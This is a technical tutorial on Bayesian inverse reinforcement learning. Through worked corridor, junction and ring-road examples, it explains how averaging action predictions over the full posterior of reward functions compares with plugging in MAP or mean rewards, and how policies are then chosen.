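# Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Predicting an Expert's Actions from the Full Posterior over Reward Functions

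## Inferring what an expert wants from what the expert does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The agent, called the expert, may be a driver, a helicopter pilot, an animal or a computer program. An observer sees the situations the expert faced and the actions it took, and looks for a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation is for the expert. In Bayesian IRL, the observer starts with a probability for every candidate reward function and updates those probabilities using the observed behaviour. The observer can then predict the expert's next action by averaging the candidates' predictions, weighted by their probabilities.

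### Markov decision processes

Most work on the problem describes the expert's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice that consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward function. For example, suppose a person in a corridor of three cells (left, middle and right) can press one of two buttons to step left or right. The cells are the states and the buttons are the actions. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each cell after each button press. Here every step succeeds, except that a step into an end wall leaves the person in place. On a slippery floor, a press might work only eight times in ten. The reward is 1 for every moment in the right cell and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts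 as 0.9 if it comes one step from now and as 0.81 if it comes after two.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The best policy in the corridor is to press right everywhere. To compare it with the alternatives one needs the optimal Q-value of an action in a state, which is the expected discounted reward of taking that action now and acting optimally ever after. Write Q(s, a) for this number and V(s) for the largest Q-value available in state s. Then

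Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (the average of V over the states that may follow).

A person in the right cell who keeps pressing right collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Pressing right in the middle cell earns nothing now and reaches the right cell one step later, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Pressing left in the middle cell leads to the left cell, where a person who turns round at once can expect 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The Q-value of pressing left is therefore 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, which is 1.71 less than that of pressing right.

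### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced the inverse problem to machine learning. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) points out that control theorists had worked on essentially the same problem, under the name of inverse optimal control, since Kalman's 1964 paper. In Russell's version, the observer has a model of the environment and measurements over time of the agent's behaviour and of what the agent senses. When the problem is framed as an MDP, the observer usually knows everything about the MDP except the reward function and has a set of demonstrations D, a list of pairs of a state and the action the expert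 took there.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) distinguishes two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. In reward learning, the goal is to find the reward function itself. A psychologist may want it as a model of how an animal or a person learns, and a poker program can better exploit a weak human opponent if it has an estimate of how much that opponent cares about money or favours certain hands. In apprenticeship learning, the observer wants to act well in the same task. In a well-known case described in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the resulting reward function. The survey also describes a task that falls between these two, forecasting what another agent will do. Its running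 example is a car that must merge into a busy motorway and needs a model of the drivers already in the lane.

An apprentice could skip the reward function and learn the expert's mapping from states to actions directly, a method called behavioural cloning. This is simpler and may be enough where conditions stay the same. Suppose someone swaps the wiring of the two buttons in the corridor. An apprentice who copied the expert's rule would still press right and move away from the rewarding cell, whereas one who had learned that the right-hand cell is good could make a new plan. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the general argument that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies. To use the reward function, however, the apprentice needs a model of the environment and has to solve a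 planning problem with it.

### Why one reward function is too few

An expert's behaviour is rarely consistent with only one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this with an MDP of four states, s0 to s3, and two actions. The expert takes action a1 in every state. In s1, that action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each; all other transitions are certain. One explanation is that s1 has a high reward, so the expert keeps trying to return there. But a high reward at s2 or s3 could also explain the behaviour, because a1 gives the expert a chance of reaching either state from s1. All three explanations fit the observed actions, but they lead to different predictions if the transitions change. If a1 no longer led from s1 to s2, an expert who cared about s2 would have a reason to look for another way there, while an expert who cared about s3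 would not.

Ng and Russell had already made this difficulty central to the subject in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They used the word degeneracy for the existence of a large set of reward functions that all make the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is the reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. To break ties among the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell preferred one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals. Later methods used other preferences. All these methods still return a single reward function, and the choice among the candidates depends more on the preference than on the evidence.

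Bajgar and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the uncertainty, and the corridor example illustrates both. First, several reward functions may fit the behaviour equally well however many demonstrations there are. A person who gets a reward of 1 in the right cell has the same optimal policy in all three cells as a person who also gets 0.1 in the middle cell, so no amount of watching them play perfectly will tell them apart. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, state that in general even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward function undetermined. Second, real demonstrations are few and cover only some states. An observer who has seen the person only in the left cell, pressing right, cannot know whether the person is drawn to the middle cell or the right one, but seeing once what the person does in the right cell would probably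 settle it. More data can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty, and a method that reports a single reward function hides both kinds.

### A probability for every reward function

The Bayesian approach keeps all the candidate reward functions and assigns a probability to each. It needs a prior, meaning the probabilities before any demonstration, and a model of how an expert with a given reward function behaves.

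Ramachandran and Amir match the prior to the kind of problem. Without other information, they treat the reward of each state as an independent draw from one common distribution. If the observer knows only the range of possible rewards, this distribution can be uniform between −Rmax and Rmax, where Rmax is the largest reward the observer will consider. In many practical problems, most states matter very little. A Gaussian prior, with density proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), or a Laplace prior, proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ), suits these problems better because both concentrate on rewards near zero. The Laplace density has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so it allows for a few large rewards among many negligible ones. For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, the paper proposes a Beta distribution with one peak at each end of the range. This density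 is symmetric, so it makes high and low rewards equally likely. An asymmetric Beta would better represent a problem with few goals.

Priors can also encode knowledge of a particular domain. Ramachandran and Amir tested this in simulated adventure games, in which an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon. Their prior correlates the rewards of neighbouring states, since whether a door is locked no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. It gave reward estimates closer to the truth than the uniform or the Gaussian prior did.

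The usual expert model is the Boltzmann-rational expert. If the expert has reward function R, the probability of action a in state s is

p(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in the state, and the Q-values are the optimal ones for R. Better actions are more likely, and an expert makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the Q-values govern the choice. At β = 0 they have no influence and the expert picks at random. As β grows without limit, the expert takes the best action with certainty. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the same two limits in terms of a temperature λ = 1/β. For the person in the middle cell, whose two options differ by 1.71, the model gives the right button a probability of 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.85 at β = 1. At β = 5 the person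 errs about twice in ten thousand presses.

Ramachandran and Amir write α for this coefficient, while Arora and Doshi write β as a divisor of the Q-value, so a reader has to check whether a paper multiplies or divides the Q-value by its coefficient.

A value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value, and halving β then restores the same action probabilities. Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, call this model the de facto standard but object that it therefore offers no reference level for an expert's reliability across different tasks. Adding a constant reward to every state does not cause the same problem, contrary to their paper, because it raises all the Q-values in a state by the same amount and cancels in the fraction. An observer unsure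 of β can infer it together with the reward, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) do in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* by giving β its own prior.

The next step is to get from one action to a whole set of demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir make two assumptions about the expert. The expert is trying to maximise total reward and is not, for instance, trying out actions at random in order to explore. And the expert's policy is stationary, which means that it does not change with time or with what has happened before. Given the reward function, each choice is then independent of the others once the state is known, and the probability of the demonstrations is a product:

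p(D | R) = p(a1 | s1, R) × p(a2 | s2, R) × … × p(ak | sk, R).

The second assumption fails if the person recorded is still learning the task, because their later choices come from a different policy than their early ones.

Bayes' theorem combines this product, the likelihood, with the prior:

p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D).

The result is the posterior over rewards, the probability of each reward function given the demonstrations. The denominator p(D) is the same for every R and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The full probability of the data also includes the probability of each state transition, but Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis prove that these factors cancel because they do not depend on the reward function. The environment still affects the posterior because the Q-values depend on it.

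The sum over actions in the expert model changes with the reward function R, so it does not cancel. Ramachandran and Amir wrote it as a normalising constant and dropped it from their calculations, but later papers, including the one by Bajgar and colleagues, write it out. Without the sum, a reward function could gain probability by making every state more valuable.

Suppose there are three hypotheses about the corridor, each with prior probability 1/3: the right cell has reward 1, the left cell has reward 1, or no cell has any reward. With β = 1, an expert in the middle cell presses the right button with probability 0.85 under the first hypothesis, 0.15 under the second and 0.5 under the third. After one such press, the posterior probabilities are 0.56, 0.10 and 0.33. After five, each on a separate visit to the middle cell, they are 0.93, 0.0002 and 0.07.

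No amount of optimal behaviour could rule out the all-zero reward function, but it becomes less probable here because an indifferent expert would press the buttons at random. Similar reward functions are still hard to tell apart. If the observer had included the person who also gets 0.1 in the middle cell, with the same prior probability as the others, that hypothesis would still be about 94 per cent as probable as the first one after five presses.

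### What researchers did with the posterior

The posterior over three hypotheses is a short list of probabilities, but when the reward in every state can take a continuous range of values, the posterior is a complicated function of many variables. Except in a few special cases it has no exact formula, so researchers have to approximate it, most often by drawing samples. For a long time they then reduced it to a point estimate, a single reward function used in place of the whole distribution.

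Ramachandran and Amir reported the posterior mean, arguing that it minimises the expected squared error of the estimated reward and that the optimal policy for the mean reward loses the least value on average over the posterior. They considered the peak of the posterior less representative because the distribution typically has several peaks.

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim argued for using the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, the peak of the posterior, instead of the mean. They objected that the mean includes infinitely many reward functions that are inconsistent with the expert's behaviour. They constructed a five-state chain in which the best policy for the MAP reward matches the expert's, while the best policy for the mean reward does not. They also showed that several earlier, non-Bayesian methods are equivalent to searching for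 the MAP reward under a suitable prior and likelihood. Much later work also uses the MAP reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) defines the Bayesian problem as finding the MAP estimate, and *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes a MAP estimate while noting that approximating the full posterior would be feasible.

Reducing the posterior to its mean or peak discards information about how many other reward functions fit the expert's behavior nearly as well, and whether those would lead the expert to act differently in a state nobody has yet observed. In 2011, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead inferred a joint distribution over reward functions and policies.

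Šošić and colleagues set out to infer the expert's intentions in order to "forecast its behavior in unobserved situations". For a new state, they compute the probability of each action given the demonstrations, averaging over the unknown goals.

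## Averaging the predictions of all reward hypotheses

Through the expert model, each reward function R gives a probability p(a | s, R) to every action a in state s. To predict the expert's next action, the observer weights these probabilities by the posterior and adds them up:

p(a | s, D) = Σ p(a | s, R) × p(R | D),

where the sum runs over all candidate reward functions. The result is the posterior predictive action distribution. If the rewards can take a continuous range of values, an integral replaces the sum. Statisticians call this operation marginalising over the unknown reward function. An observer who is also unsure of β marginalises over both, which is easy with the method of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis because each of their posterior samples contains a reward function and a value of β.

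Fragoso and Louzada (2015) give the same rule as the general formula of Bayesian model averaging, which applies to any quantity that several statistical models all predict, such as a future observation. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, each reward function together with the expert model is one statistical model.

The formula follows from the rules of probability and two assumptions. Without any assumptions,

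p(a | s, D) = Σ p(a | s, R, D) × p(R | s, D).

The observer removes D from the first factor by using the same independence assumption that made the likelihood a product. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states this assumption in terms of Q-values. A person who alternates between two routes for variety violates it.

The observer removes s from the second factor by assuming that finding the expert in state s gives no evidence about the reward function beyond D. This holds if the observer chose the state, or saw every action that led there and included it in D. It fails if the expert walked there unseen, because people tend to end up in places they like. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) uses such evidence to compute a posterior over reward parameters from one observed state. An observer who didn't see how the expert reached s should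 update on s before averaging.

The alternative to averaging is a plug-in prediction, p(a | s, R̂), where R̂ is a point estimate such as the MAP reward or the posterior mean. Papers such as *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* extract a point estimate from posterior samples. Given N samples R1, …, RN, the averaged prediction is the mean of p(a | s, R1), …, p(a | s, RN). Averaging often takes little extra computation, since a sampler that computes the likelihood from Q-values already has the Q-values for every reward function it kept.

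### The junction example

Suppose a person at a junction can go Left, Right or Middle, with no further choices on any path. The observer has three hypotheses about the person's reward function. Under H1, the optimal Q-values of Left, Right and Middle are 10, 0 and 7. Under H2 and H3, they are 0, 10 and 7. H2 and H3 differ only in the rewards of states off these paths.

The hypotheses start with equal probabilities. The observer has seen one action, taken somewhere else, which had probability 0.8 under H1 and 0.6 under each of the other two. Dividing each likelihood by their sum, 2.0, gives posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

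With β = 1, the Boltzmann-rational expert model requires the exponentials of the Q-values. Under H1 these are about 22,026 for Left, 1 for Right and 1,097 for Middle, so the action probabilities are 0.953, 0.00004 and 0.047. Under H2 and H3, Left and Right change places. The averaged prediction is therefore

- Left: 0.4 × 0.953 + 0.6 × 0.00004 = 0.381
- Right: 0.4 × 0.00004 + 0.6 × 0.953 = 0.572
- Middle: 0.047, the same as under every hypothesis.

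The MAP reward is H1. Plugging it in gives Left a probability of 0.953 and Right a probability of 0.00004, although the observer thinks the person more likely than not prefers Right. This happens because H2 and H3 split the probability that the person prefers Right. If the observer had treated them as one hypothesis, that hypothesis would have had a probability of 0.6 and the plug-in prediction would have been reversed. The averaged prediction would have stayed the same.

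Plugging in the mean reward causes a different error. It makes Middle the most likely choice, although every hypothesis gives Middle less than a one-in-twenty chance. Since there are no choices after the junction, the Q-values for the mean reward are the averages of the Q-values under the three hypotheses, which are 4 for Left, 6 for Right and 7 for Middle. (Where later choices matter, they can be lower than those averages, because optimal Q-values are a convex function of the reward, as Choi and Kim prove.) The predicted probabilities are then 0.035 for Left, 0.259 for Right and 0.705 for Middle. The error arises because the mean reward describes a person who moderately likes both the left and the right path, and the observer does not believe that such a person exists.

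### Predicting the expert or an ideal agent

Šošić and colleagues point out that p(a | s, R) can be either the noisy expert model, if the observer wants to predict what the expert will do, or the optimal policy for R, which puts all the probability on the best action. With the optimal policy, the average at the junction is 0.4 for Left, 0.6 for Right and 0 for Middle. These are the probabilities that each action is best under the person's true reward function.

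A driver merging into traffic needs the noisy version, because other drivers' mistakes can cause a crash. Improving on the expert requires the optimal version. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis aim for this kind of improvement, using a suboptimal agent's behaviour to derive policies that serve its preferences better than its actual policy does.

At β = 1 the two averages are close. But if the person is much more erratic, with β = 0.05, and the posterior is still 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the noisy average is 0.310 for Left, 0.342 for Right and 0.349 for Middle. Middle is now the most likely action because it is fairly good under every hypothesis, even though it isn't the best under any of them. The average that assumes optimal actions still gives Middle a probability of zero.

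In both versions, the observer should use the noisy model to compute the posterior. Otherwise a single slip by the expert would rule out every reward function for which that action was a mistake, possibly including the true one.

Singh, Chopin and Whiteley (2012), in *Bayesian learning of noisy Markov decision processes*, used the noisy version to predict a Tetris player's moves. In their model, the player adds a random Gaussian error to the value of each possible move and picks the move with the highest total. The resulting move probabilities have no simple formula, so they estimated these by simulation. For each sample from the posterior, they drew new errors and recorded which move had the highest total. The share of samples in which a move was recorded is an estimate of its posterior predictive probability, and they predicted the move with the largest share.

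They described each board by three features: the height of the highest occupied square, the number of empty squares with an occupied square above them, and the unevenness of the columns. Of the 500 moves a person played, up to 100 were used for learning and the remaining 400 for testing. They concluded that even three features capture significant information about how the person plays.

Singh and colleagues also tested the method on simulated players whose values they knew. The most skilful of these players survived all 500 moves of its game. After learning from 100 of its moves, the method played the moves it predicted this player would make, and survived at least 250 moves in 80 of 100 games. They mention that predicting from a point estimate would take less computation when there are many samples, but they did not try it, so their results do not show how much the averaging contributed.

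### Why the average has the lowest expected log loss

One way to score a probabilistic prediction is the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that actually occurred. Its unit is the nat. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.00004 costs about 10. For the prediction from the MAP reward, the expected loss under the posterior is

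0.381 × 0.05 + 0.572 × 10.05 + 0.047 × 3.05 = 5.91 nats.

The table compares the three predictions with a uniform guess.

| Prediction | Left | Right | Middle | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.381 | 0.572 | 0.047 | 0.83 |
| MAP reward plugged in | 0.953 | 0.00004 | 0.047 | 5.91 |
| Mean reward plugged in | 0.035 | 0.259 | 0.705 | 2.06 |
| Uniform guess | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.10 |

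Both plug-in predictions do worse than an observer who has learned nothing and gives every action the same probability.

No other prediction can have a lower expected loss than the average. Let q(a) be any prediction for state s. If the true reward function is R, its expected loss is −Σ p(a | s, R) ln q(a), summing over the actions. Weighting this by p(R | D) and summing over R gives

L(q) = −Σ p(a | s, D) ln q(a).

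Now write p(a) for the averaged prediction p(a | s, D) and compare the two losses:

L(p) − L(q) = Σ p(a) ln [q(a)/p(a)] ≤ Σ p(a) [q(a)/p(a) − 1] = Σ q(a) − Σ p(a) = 0.

The inequality holds because ln x is never larger than x − 1. The two are equal only at x = 1, so any prediction that differs from the average has a strictly higher expected loss.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the outcome's true distribution and no other. The log score is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

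At the junction, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.53 for the average, 0.67 for the uniform guess and 1.18 for each plug-in prediction. The large gap between the two plug-in predictions in the table therefore arises because log loss heavily penalizes probabilities near zero, but the advantage of averaging does not depend on that penalty.

Fragoso and Louzada credit Madigan and Raftery (1994) with showing more generally that model averaging predicts with lower risk under a logarithmic score than a single model does. The tutorial *Bayesian Model Averaging* explains that analysts become overconfident when they select one model and proceed as if it had generated the data. An observer who predicts from H1 alone becomes overconfident in the same way.

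The average has a lower expected loss overall, but not under every hypothesis. If H1 is true, its expected loss is 1.06 nats, against 0.19 for the MAP plug-in prediction. If H2 or H3 is true, its expected loss is 0.68 nats, against 9.72 for the plug-in. By averaging, the observer accepts an extra loss of 0.87 nats under H1 to avoid an extra loss of about 9 nats under H2 or H3.

The proof assumes that p(a | s, D) is the right distribution for computing expected losses, which requires both the prior and the expert model to be right. Either could be wrong. If people who prefer the right-hand path are much rarer than the prior implies, or if the person does not plan as the Boltzmann model describes, another prediction may do better than the average.

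### When averaging changes nothing

If almost all the posterior probability is on one reward function, the averaged and plug-in predictions are nearly equal. For example, if the observer sees the person go Left at the junction, the probability of H1 rises from 0.4 to 0.9999, and the averaged probability of Left on a later visit is within 0.0001 of the plug-in value.

How soon this happens depends on how informative the demonstrations are. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, a person played the same sequence of 100 Tetris blocks under time limits of 10, 5, 3 and 1 seconds per move, and completed 100, 72, 55 and 17 moves in time, respectively. The posterior over the weights of the three features was narrower with more moves to learn from. Its peaks also shifted markedly between the 72-move and 100-move records. Singh and colleagues attribute the shift to the additional data, though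 the person may also have played differently with ten seconds to think than with five. An observer who relied on the peak after 72 moves would have overestimated how settled it was.

The average also equals a plug-in prediction if all the plausible reward functions give the same action probabilities in the state in question. Suppose further demonstrations rule out H1 but leave the observer completely unsure whether H2 or H3 is true. Both give Right a probability of 0.953 at the junction, so their average is also 0.953, and the uncertainty about the reward does not affect this prediction.

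Even when the reward functions agree on the best action, plugging in the mean reward can give different probabilities from averaging the predictions. Suppose there are two actions and two equally probable hypotheses, and Left is better by 1 under the first hypothesis and by 5 under the second. With β = 1, the probabilities of Left are 0.73 and 0.99, which average to 0.86. Plugging in the mean difference of 3 gives 0.95. Left is the most likely action either way, but the plug-in prediction gives the alternative only about a third of the probability that averaging does.

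### Changing how the rewards are written

When rewards are continuous, any single reward function has probability zero, and the posterior is a density, or probability per unit of reward. Its height depends on the scale used for the rewards. A change of scale that stretches one region and compresses another lowers the density in the first and raises it in the second, so the peak can move.

Suppose an observer is uncertain only about a reward r between 0 and 1, and has posterior density 2(1 − r), which peaks at r = 0. A second observer has the same beliefs but describes the reward by its square root, u = √r. The density of u is 4u(1 − u²), which peaks at u = 0.577, or r = 1/3. The two observers assign the same probability to every range of rewards but report different MAP rewards.

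The two observers' predictions can also differ a lot. If pressing the right button is worth 10r more than pressing the left one, and β = 1, the first observer uses their MAP reward to predict the right button with probability 0.50, and the second uses theirs to predict it with probability 0.97. If they average over the posterior instead, both get 0.88, because substituting u² for r does not change the value of the integral. The posterior mean also depends on whether the observer uses r or u. The mean of r is 0.33, while the mean of u is 0.53, which corresponds to r = 0.28.

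Singh and colleagues made such a change of variable, inferring the optimal state values V instead of the rewards. Bajgar and colleagues work mainly with optimal Q-values, because computing rewards from Q-values takes one step, whereas computing Q-values from rewards requires solving a planning problem. With discounting, expected reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one-to-one, so averaging the Boltzmann probabilities over Q-values gives the same prediction as averaging them over the corresponding rewards.

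The peak does not carry over in this way. In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, changing from rewards to state values multiplies the density by |det(I − γP)|, where I is the identity matrix and P is the transition matrix under the optimal policy. This factor is 0.1 for reward functions that make it best to press right everywhere, and 0.01 for those that make it best to stay at either end once there. If the density over rewards had an equally high peak in each group, the peaks would differ tenfold in the density over values. This counts against the MAP reward that Choi and Kim prefer, at least as a basis for prediction, since the result depends on whether we describe the hypotheses by rewards or by values, which has nothing to do with the expert.

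### Predicting several actions in a row

Suppose the person will pass the junction on two separate trips, and the observer wants the probability of Left on the first and Right on the second. Multiplying the two averaged probabilities gives 0.381 × 0.572 = 0.218. This is far too high, because the same reward function governs both trips. The two choices are independent only once the reward function is given, so the observer has to multiply within each hypothesis and average afterwards:

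p(a1, a2 | s1, s2, D) = Σ p(a1 | s1, R) × p(a2 | s2, R) × p(R | D).

Under each of the three hypotheses, one of the two actions has probability 0.953 and the other 0.00004, so the joint probability of the two actions is about 0.00004. The probability that the person goes Left twice or Right twice is 0.907, whereas multiplying the averages would give 0.472.

An observer who watches the first trip can reach the same result one step at a time. After seeing Left, the observer updates the posterior, and the probability of Right on the second trip falls from 0.572 to about 0.0001. Multiplying 0.381 by this number gives 0.00004 again. On average, updating reduces the log loss on the second trip from 0.83 to 0.22 nats. If the person goes Middle on the first trip, however, the posterior doesn't change, because Middle is equally probable under every hypothesis.

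In practice, the observer needs to update quickly as actions come in. Singh and colleagues designed their sampler for a complete batch of data. For actions that arrive gradually, they suggest sequential Monte Carlo methods, which approximate a series of posteriors as the data accumulate.

An observer who must forecast a whole route in advance cannot update the posterior along the way. The observer can instead draw a reward function from the posterior, simulate the entire route with it, and repeat this many times. Drawing a new reward function at every step would produce routes on which the person seems to keep changing goals, even though each step has the correct averaged probability.

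To fit their model, Bajgar and colleagues write the probability of the demonstrations as a product of averaged probabilities, one for each demonstrated state-action pair. This product equals the joint probability only if the Q-values behind different demonstrations are independent, but their model includes correlations between Q-values because MDPs generally have them. The product is a convenient training objective, and the averaged prediction for any single action is unaffected, but the product should not be used to forecast a whole sequence of actions.

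The figure of 0.218 would be correct if the person's reward function on the second trip were an independent draw from the posterior. Šošić and colleagues draw a related distinction between experts with fixed and with changing intentions. An expert whose intentions change may well act differently on returning to a state, but one whose intentions are fixed has no reason to, so only a mistake can explain a different action there.

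If the observer had allowed a 1 per cent chance that the person's reward function changes in this way between trips, seeing Left and then Right would raise that chance to about 98 per cent. An observer who had ruled out any change would have to conclude that the person made a mistake that lost them a lot of reward.

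## Choosing an action: the MAP policy and its alternatives

An averaged prediction gives a probability to every action, but a robot that has to act in the expert's place must settle on one. Šošić and colleagues do this with the maximum a posteriori (MAP) policy, which takes the action with the highest posterior predictive probability in each state:

π(s) = the action a with the largest p(a | s, D).

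At the junction, the MAP policy is to go Right, which has a predicted probability of 0.572. Singh and colleagues used the same rule to choose their predicted Tetris moves.

### The best single guess

No other rule has a better chance of matching the expert's action in a given state. Suppose the apprentice takes action a with probability q(a). The chance that the expert takes the same action is

Σ q(a) × p(a | s, D),

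which is a weighted average of the predicted probabilities and so cannot exceed the largest of them. The apprentice reaches that maximum by always taking the most probable action. An apprentice who instead draws an action at random from the prediction matches the person at the junction with probability 0.381² + 0.572² + 0.047² = 0.47, compared with 0.57 for the MAP policy.

The MAP policy also depends on which version of the average the observer uses. At β = 1 it goes Right with either version, but for the erratic person with β = 0.05, it goes Middle if the average uses the noisy expert model and Right if the average assumes optimal actions.

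### Other rules for the same posterior

The apprentice could also ask how much each action is worth. The table gives the relevant numbers for the junction with β = 1.

| Action | Chance of matching the person | Chance of being the best action | Expected value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.381 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 |
| Right | 0.572 | 0.6 | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.047 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The optimal policy for the MAP reward, H1, goes Left. The MAP policy is a different rule, despite the similar name. It adds the probabilities of H2 and H3 together and goes Right. The mean-reward policy, which is optimal for the posterior average of the reward functions, goes Middle. Middle is never the best action, but it guarantees a reward of 7.

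A risk-averse apprentice also chooses Middle, because its worst-case value of 7 is the highest of any action. The worst case is a crude measure when there are many hypotheses, because one very improbable reward function can determine the choice. Bajgar and colleagues instead use the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 10 per cent level, which is the average return over the worst tenth of the posterior. They derive a mean-reward policy and a CVaR-maximising policy from each posterior they compute.

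The mean-reward and CVaR policies agree at the junction only because Middle is worth 7, which is more than Right's expected value of 6. If Middle were worth 5, the mean-reward policy would go Right, despite a 40 per cent chance of getting nothing, while the CVaR policy would still go Middle.

### Choices that do not fit together

The MAP policy chooses an action separately in each state, and these choices may not form a sensible plan. Suppose an apprentice has to take a driver's car home. The driver lives off one of the three exits of a ring road, and the observer considers each exit equally likely. Leaving at the right exit earns a reward of 1, and leaving at a wrong one ends the trip with no reward. If a means carrying on and b means leaving, the best policy at the three exits is (b, a, a) when the home is off the first exit, (a, b, a) when it is off the second, and (a, a, b) when it is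 off the third.

At every exit, carrying on is the best action under two of the three hypotheses, so its probability is 2/3. The MAP policy is therefore (a, a, a), which is not the best policy under any hypothesis. An apprentice who follows it circles the ring road forever and earns no reward, wherever the driver lives.

(a, a, a) is still the best choice for matching the driver at as many exits as possible on average. It agrees with the driver's policy at two of the three exits under every hypothesis, whereas (a, a, b) agrees at all three with probability 1/3 and at only one otherwise, an average of 1.67. But an apprentice who wants to get the whole policy right should choose the most probable whole policy. Here the three candidates tie, since each is entirely right with probability 1/3, while (a, a, a) never is. At the junction there is only one choice to make, so both goals lead to the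 same action.

A policy can still be good even if it is optimal under none of the hypotheses. The mean reward on the ring road is 1/3 at each home. With γ = 0.9 per exit, leaving at once is worth 0.33 and waiting for the next exit is worth 0.30, so the mean-reward policy is (b, b, b). That policy is not optimal under any hypothesis either, but it gets the car home a third of the time, and no plan can do better without more information about where the driver lives.

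Choosing the action with the highest average optimal Q-value also fails, although at the junction it gives the same answer as the mean-reward policy. At the first exit, carrying on is worth 0.9, 0.81 or 0.729, depending on whether the home is off the second exit, the third or the first. The average is 0.81, compared with 0.33 for leaving. The same holds at every exit, so this apprentice also circles for ever. Each optimal Q-value is the value of an action if the driver acts optimally from the next step on. That requires knowing where the home is, which the apprentice does not learn by carrying on.

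### Why the mean reward is enough

Ramachandran and Amir justify the mean-reward policy with a theorem about an apprentice's expected loss. If the true reward function is R, the loss of a policy π in state s is V*(s, R) − V^π(s, R), the value of the best policy for R minus the value of π. The apprentice must choose π without knowing R.

The argument depends on the fact that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, a person who starts in the middle cell and always presses right spends one moment there and then stays in the right cell, which contributes 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted moments. The value of this policy is therefore

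V = 1 × R(middle) + 9 × R(right).

In general, V^π(s, R) is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the discounted number of times π visits that state. These multipliers depend on the policy and the transitions but not on the rewards. If R(middle) is 0 and R(right) is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected value of pressing right is 4.5, the same as if R(right) were known to be 0.5.

It follows that the expected value of any policy under the posterior equals its value for the mean reward R̄. The expected loss in state s is

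E[V*(s, R)] − V^π(s, R̄).

The first term doesn't depend on the apprentice's choice, so the apprentice minimises the loss by maximising the second term. An optimal policy for R̄ does this in all states at once. The theorem therefore lets the apprentice solve one ordinary planning problem instead of searching for a policy that does well across the whole posterior.

The theorem as printed goes further than this. It states that, "for all p", the mean-reward policy minimises the expected p-norm of the losses across all states (the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers). The argument works for p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the losses, and for any weighted sum, such as one that weights each state by the chance of starting there. It fails for p = 2, as a small example shows.

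Two hypotheses, G1 and G2, are equally likely. In the first of two states, action A loses 1 if G1 is true and action B loses 2 if G2 is true. In the second, C loses 1 if G1 is true and D loses 0.98 if G2 is true. All other losses are zero. The mean-reward policy takes A in the first state (expected loss 0.5, versus 1 for B) and D in the second (0.49, versus 0.5 for C).

| Policy | Losses under G1 | Losses under G2 | Expected sum | Expected 2-norm |
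|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D (mean reward) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A and C | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Two losses of 1 have a sum of 2 but a 2-norm of only 1.41, so this measure favours a policy whose losses all occur under the same hypothesis. The expected sum does not depend on whether the losses occur under the same hypothesis.

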